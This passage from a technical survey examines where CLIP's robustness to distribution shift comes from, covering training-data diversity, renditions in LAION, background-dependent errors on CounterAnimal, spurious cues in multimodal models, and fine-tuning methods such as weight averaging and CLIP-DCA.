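CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the choice of images, the captions, the sentences used for classification, and the contrastive loss. Taori and colleagues had already ruled out the number of images in tests with random fractions of ImageNet.

To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained some models on the images and captions with CLIP's loss, and others on the same images with ordinary category labels. When accuracy on shifted test sets was plotted against ImageNet accuracy, both groups of models fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective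 robustness.

The contrastive loss did not explain the gain either. Several methods that apply such a loss to ImageNet pictures without captions had little or no effective robustness. Changing the classification sentences in over a hundred ways affected accuracy considerably, but any increase in effective robustness was only as large as replacing some of the model's answers with random guesses would produce.

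The remaining explanation for CLIP's robustness was the choice of training images. To test it, Fang and colleagues used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images that does improve CLIP's robustness. They trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same collection. Captions therefore matter mainly because they make it easy to train on varied images that nobody has labelled.

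The experiments show that the source of the images matters, but they do not show which property of the source is responsible. Fang and colleagues credit its diversity, but they did not vary diversity separately from the source's other properties. A varied collection could teach a network features that work in new domains, or it could include images from the domains that are treated as unseen.

### Drawings in the training data

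Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, examined the second possibility with LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04%. CLIP's accuracy was up to 69% on the duplicated sketches and 35% on sketches with no close counterpart.

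They then made LAION as unlike the test set as ImageNet is:

1. For each test sketch, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
2. Remove every LAION image that is more similar to the sketch than that one.
3. Train CLIP from scratch on what remains.

Removing close matches to the test images cut 8.3 million of about 201 million images from CLIP's training data. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still far above the roughly 14% expected of a model trained on ImageNet with the same standard accuracy. The close matches therefore explained only about a seventh of CLIP's lead over such a model.

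But removing the images closest to each test sketch does not remove all sketches. If the test set contains a sketch of a dog, the procedure removes similar dog sketches but can leave sketches of cats, from which a network can learn what sketches look like. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues later found that at least 6.4% of the filtered collection still consisted of renditions such as drawings, paintings and clip art (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024).

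In the 2024 study, the researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions. The classifiers identified 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. The researchers trained CLIP on the photographs alone and on equally large mixtures of photographs and renditions. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets.

| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
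|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when they were filtered out of its training data. The proportional loss was about the same with training sets of only 4 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs would close the gap. If anything, the 17.8% accuracy is too high, because some renditions may have remained in the training data. The classifier that selected photographs was set to be right about 98% of the time when it accepted an image, so around a million of the 57 million images may not have been photographs.

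Training on photographs did help with renditions, as models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on them. On ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and a set of difficult photographs, training on photographs alone gave the same effective robustness as training on all of LAION. But those test sets also contain photographs, and a web collection may well include similar scenes.

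Broader pretraining data, then, mostly helps with drawings by including them, so they are no longer an unseen domain. This is valuable to someone who needs a model that works on drawings, but a high score on drawings does not predict success on images that are rare on the web, such as scans from a new medical device. The same problem affects segmentation of street scenes. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* describes a shift from methods that extract general features from the training domain to methods that preserve what a model learned from broad pretraining. The survey also warns that using extra real images sidesteps the problem of unseen domains, because the supposedly new domain also consists of real photographs.

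### A harder set of domains

Standard benchmarks may also be too easy because their domains are so similar. In *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how unfamiliar the images from one domain were to a network trained on another. Domains from the same benchmark clustered together, so moving between them is a smaller shift than moving to a different benchmark.

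They therefore fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, tested it on 33 other datasets, and scored each dataset's distance from ImageNet. Fine-tuning helped less on more distant datasets, with a correlation of −0.76. The distance combined a score for the images with one for the category names. The image score alone had a correlation of only −0.10, and the name score alone −0.61. Much of the difficulty may come from unfamiliar categories, which is a different problem from recognising familiar objects in a new domain.

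Retraining CLIP without a given domain takes a lot of compute, so Son and colleagues also tried to remove a domain from the trained model. They trained its image network to represent pictures from DomainNet, a collection in six styles, in a way indistinguishable from random noise, while continuing ordinary training on 595,000 captioned images. Accuracy fell from 57.9% to 45.5% on DomainNet's sketches and from 12.1% to 0.3% on its quick line drawings. It also fell from 80.5% to 73.3% on DomainNet's photographs, and from 51.1% to 45.5% on average across the 33 other datasets. Because the model became weaker in general, not only on drawings, it only approximates a model trained without them.

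### Animals on unusual backgrounds

More varied pretraining data could still reduce dataset bias, even if it does not help on unseen domains. But large collections have biases of their own, as Liu and He's dataset-classification experiments showed, and CLIP's loss does not discourage the model from using them. If most pictures captioned "polar bear" show snow, the model can use the snow to match a picture to its caption.

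Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test set called CounterAnimal to measure how much CLIP models' accuracy depends on the background of an image. They collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature website iNaturalist and labelled the backgrounds. For each animal, they compared one CLIP model's accuracy on the backgrounds where it did best and worst. That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. For vultures, its accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

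The table shows results for other models. ViT-B and ViT-L are smaller and larger vision transformers, and ConvNeXt-L is a large convolutional network.

| Model | Training data | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million pairs | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | DFN, 2 billion filtered pairs | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
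| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion filtered pairs | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| Ordinary, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| Ordinary, ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Larger networks and carefully filtered data helped, but five times as much data from the same source made almost no difference. Among models with 85% accuracy on easy backgrounds, the ImageNet models had drops 4.4 points smaller than the CLIP models. At 89% accuracy, the difference was about 1.7 points.

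Wang and colleagues chose the animals and backgrounds from one CLIP model's errors, which puts similar models at a disadvantage, so their results do not show that CLIP relies on backgrounds more than ImageNet models do in general. Most of the older test sets put ImageNet models at a disadvantage instead, because researchers designed them around those models' weaknesses. Together, the results suggest that each kind of training data introduces its own spurious features.

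Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on images in which the background colour matched the object 80% of the time. When tested on images with other background colours, models trained with CLIP's own loss did not do meaningfully better than models trained in the ordinary way, even when the training captions named both the object and the background colour. Naming the background colour was therefore not enough to stop the model from relying on it.

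The background may not explain the whole drop on CounterAnimal. A flamingo against the sky is usually flying, so its shape changes along with its background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models with a method that isolates the animal from its surroundings. For two of the strongest models, the drop stayed almost the same, at around 10 and 6 points.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, reached a similar conclusion by blocking parts of each image inside CLIP and measuring how much the match with the predicted category weakened. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones, but they attributed only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors to the background. By these figures, errors attributed to the background account for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. Most of the other errors were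 confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

This method probably misses some reliance on backgrounds. Suppose a model distinguishes two similar birds partly by the water behind one of them, and it misidentifies that bird when it appears on dry land. The part of the image that best supports the wrong answer is now the bird, so the method would attribute the error to the bird even though the missing water caused it.

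Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to vary the background while keeping the object fixed, placing objects from 33 ImageNet categories on 20 backgrounds each. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, though it barely changed for some categories and fell by more than 50 points for others. Some of the loss may come from the editing itself, which can distort the object or leave visible traces.

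CLIP seems to resist some of the spurious features that mislead ImageNet classifiers. *From What to How* (2025) tested several versions on pictures that contain only a spurious cue, including 50 cues already known from ImageNet. CLIP separated these pictures from real examples better than linear classifiers did, and larger versions did best. CLIP did much worse when a category name was ambiguous, such as "crane", or when the image contained misleading text.

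### Spurious cues in multimodal models

Newer multimodal models connect an image network to a large language model and can answer questions about a picture. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected questions that such models answer wrongly because they rely on a spurious cue. For example, a model may answer that the weather is rainy in a sunny picture because someone is holding an umbrella.

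They started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o itself picked out 1,717 errors that might come from a spurious cue, and people accepted 194 of them. For each one, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 questions on which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. These are some of the results, for models released in 2024 and early 2025:

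| Model | Original images with the cue | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The other models scored below chance on questions selected from GPT-4o's errors, so they share many of its weaknesses. But the scores do not measure how common such errors are. The 124 questions are about 1% of GPT-4o's original errors, although the strict selection must have excluded many genuine cases.

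Telling GPT-4o to look for spurious features before answering raised its accuracy on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. After Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL, a seven-billion-parameter model, on generated images for some of the cues, its accuracy on cues it had not trained on rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points. In every training example with a cue, the answer the cue suggests is wrong, so the model may have learned a new shortcut of avoiding the obvious answer.

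The most recent test, *CueClash* (Dan, 2026), evaluated much stronger models. It tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on computer-generated scenes of simple objects, with questions about the objects' positions and sizes. In one scene, a cube looks too wide to pass between two other objects because it is closer to the camera. In the image, the cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap is 60 pixels, but in the scene itself the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85. All three models answered that the cube did not fit, but they answered correctly when shown a map of the scene from above.

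Dan balanced the questions so that the flat appearance of the image suggested the right answer exactly half the time. At low reasoning effort, the models were 18 to 37 points less accurate when appearances were misleading. At one difficulty level, GPT-5.5 answered 96.0% of questions correctly when appearances helped and 61.0% when they misled. Some of the misleading questions were also harder for other reasons, such as one object hiding another. Excluding the two kinds of question most affected reduced the differences to 7 to 29 points. On real photographs, the models' accuracy dropped by 10 to 22 points when the lower of two objects was farther away, contrary to the usual pattern.

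These cues are useful beyond any one dataset. In randomly arranged scenes, four of the five gave the right answer 82% to 99% of the time, so a model that uses them will do well on most photographs from any source. People also correct only partly for perspective, and Opus 5.5 corrected for it about as much in the maps it drew of the scenes. The result is still relevant to dataset bias because it shows that models trained very broadly depend on cues that are usually, but not always, right.

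Given the objects' coordinates and a definition of each relation, the models answered 99% to 100% of the questions correctly, so they could reason about the scenes. In two smaller open models, Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B, Dan could read the objects' true positions from the language model's internal features, but the maps these models drew lost much of this information. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) reports a similar result for images edited to contradict what is usually true. In three multimodal models, the researchers could reconstruct the edited content from the final layer, but the models did not use it in their answers.

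### Robustness lost in fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a broadly pretrained model on a narrower dataset to improve its accuracy on one task. Andreassen and colleagues, cited by Fang and colleagues, found that effective robustness falls almost continuously during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary photographs does nothing to preserve features that are useful only for drawings, and it reinforces any spurious feature of the new dataset.

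When Son and colleagues fine-tuned the original CLIP on ImageNet, every method that retrained the whole network did worse than the model without fine-tuning on the most distant of the 33 datasets. Methods that change only a small number of weights did better there, with gains of 1% to 2%.

Weight averaging, introduced by Wortsman and colleagues in 2022 as WiSE-FT, tries to keep both the new accuracy and the old robustness. If θ₀ is the list of weights before fine-tuning and θ₁ the list afterwards, the final model uses:

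θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁, with α between 0 and 1

For a linear classifier, averaging the two models' weights is the same as averaging their scores. Suppose the original model scores the correct label for a sketch 2 points above a wrong label, and the fine-tuned model scores it 1 point below. With α = 0.5, the averaged model scores the correct label 0.5 points above the wrong one. Deep networks are not linear, but averaging their weights can still work because both sets of weights share a starting point.

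Son and colleagues, who developed the CLIP-DCA method, tested weight averaging on the version of CLIP that had partly forgotten DomainNet. CoOp changes only the text that accompanies the category names.

| Accuracy on | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketches | Difficult photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 48.8% | 41.8% | 30.7% | 18.2% | 52.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.8% | 58.4% | 34.7% | 15.0% | 52.6% |
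| Weight averaging | 72.9% | 61.3% | 40.0% | 9.4% | 43.0% |
| CoOp | 53.3% | 46.2% | 29.1% | 16.1% | 52.8% |
| CLIP-DCA | 75.3% | 64.1% | 40.3% | 22.3% | 60.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning gained 21 points on ImageNet but only 4 on sketches, and it lost 3 on difficult photographs. Weight averaging did better than ordinary fine-tuning on sketches (40.0% compared with 34.7%), but worse than both it and the starting model on difficult photographs and renditions. The averaged model apparently used a new classification layer in place of CLIP's text network, so the "ordinary fine-tuning" row is not the model that went into the average, and the new layer may have caused some of the loss. The starting model had also already lost some of its robustness, so there was less to preserve.

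CLIP-DCA gives the image network a second output that learns to describe an image's style from 4,096 generated pictures in 512 styles. It then trains the classification output to be uncorrelated with the style output, so the network can keep information about style without using it to choose a category. Domain-adversarial training, which pushes the whole image network to discard that information, averaged 42.5% on the 33 datasets, compared with 43.6% for ordinary fine-tuning and 48.6% for CLIP-DCA.

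A simpler remedy is to include some varied data in fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet alone lowered average accuracy on the 33 datasets from 45.5% to 43.6%. When Son and colleagues added the 595,000 captioned images to the same training, the average rose to 49.0%, slightly more than CLIP-DCA achieved without them. Combining CLIP-DCA with the captioned images raised it to 52.1%.
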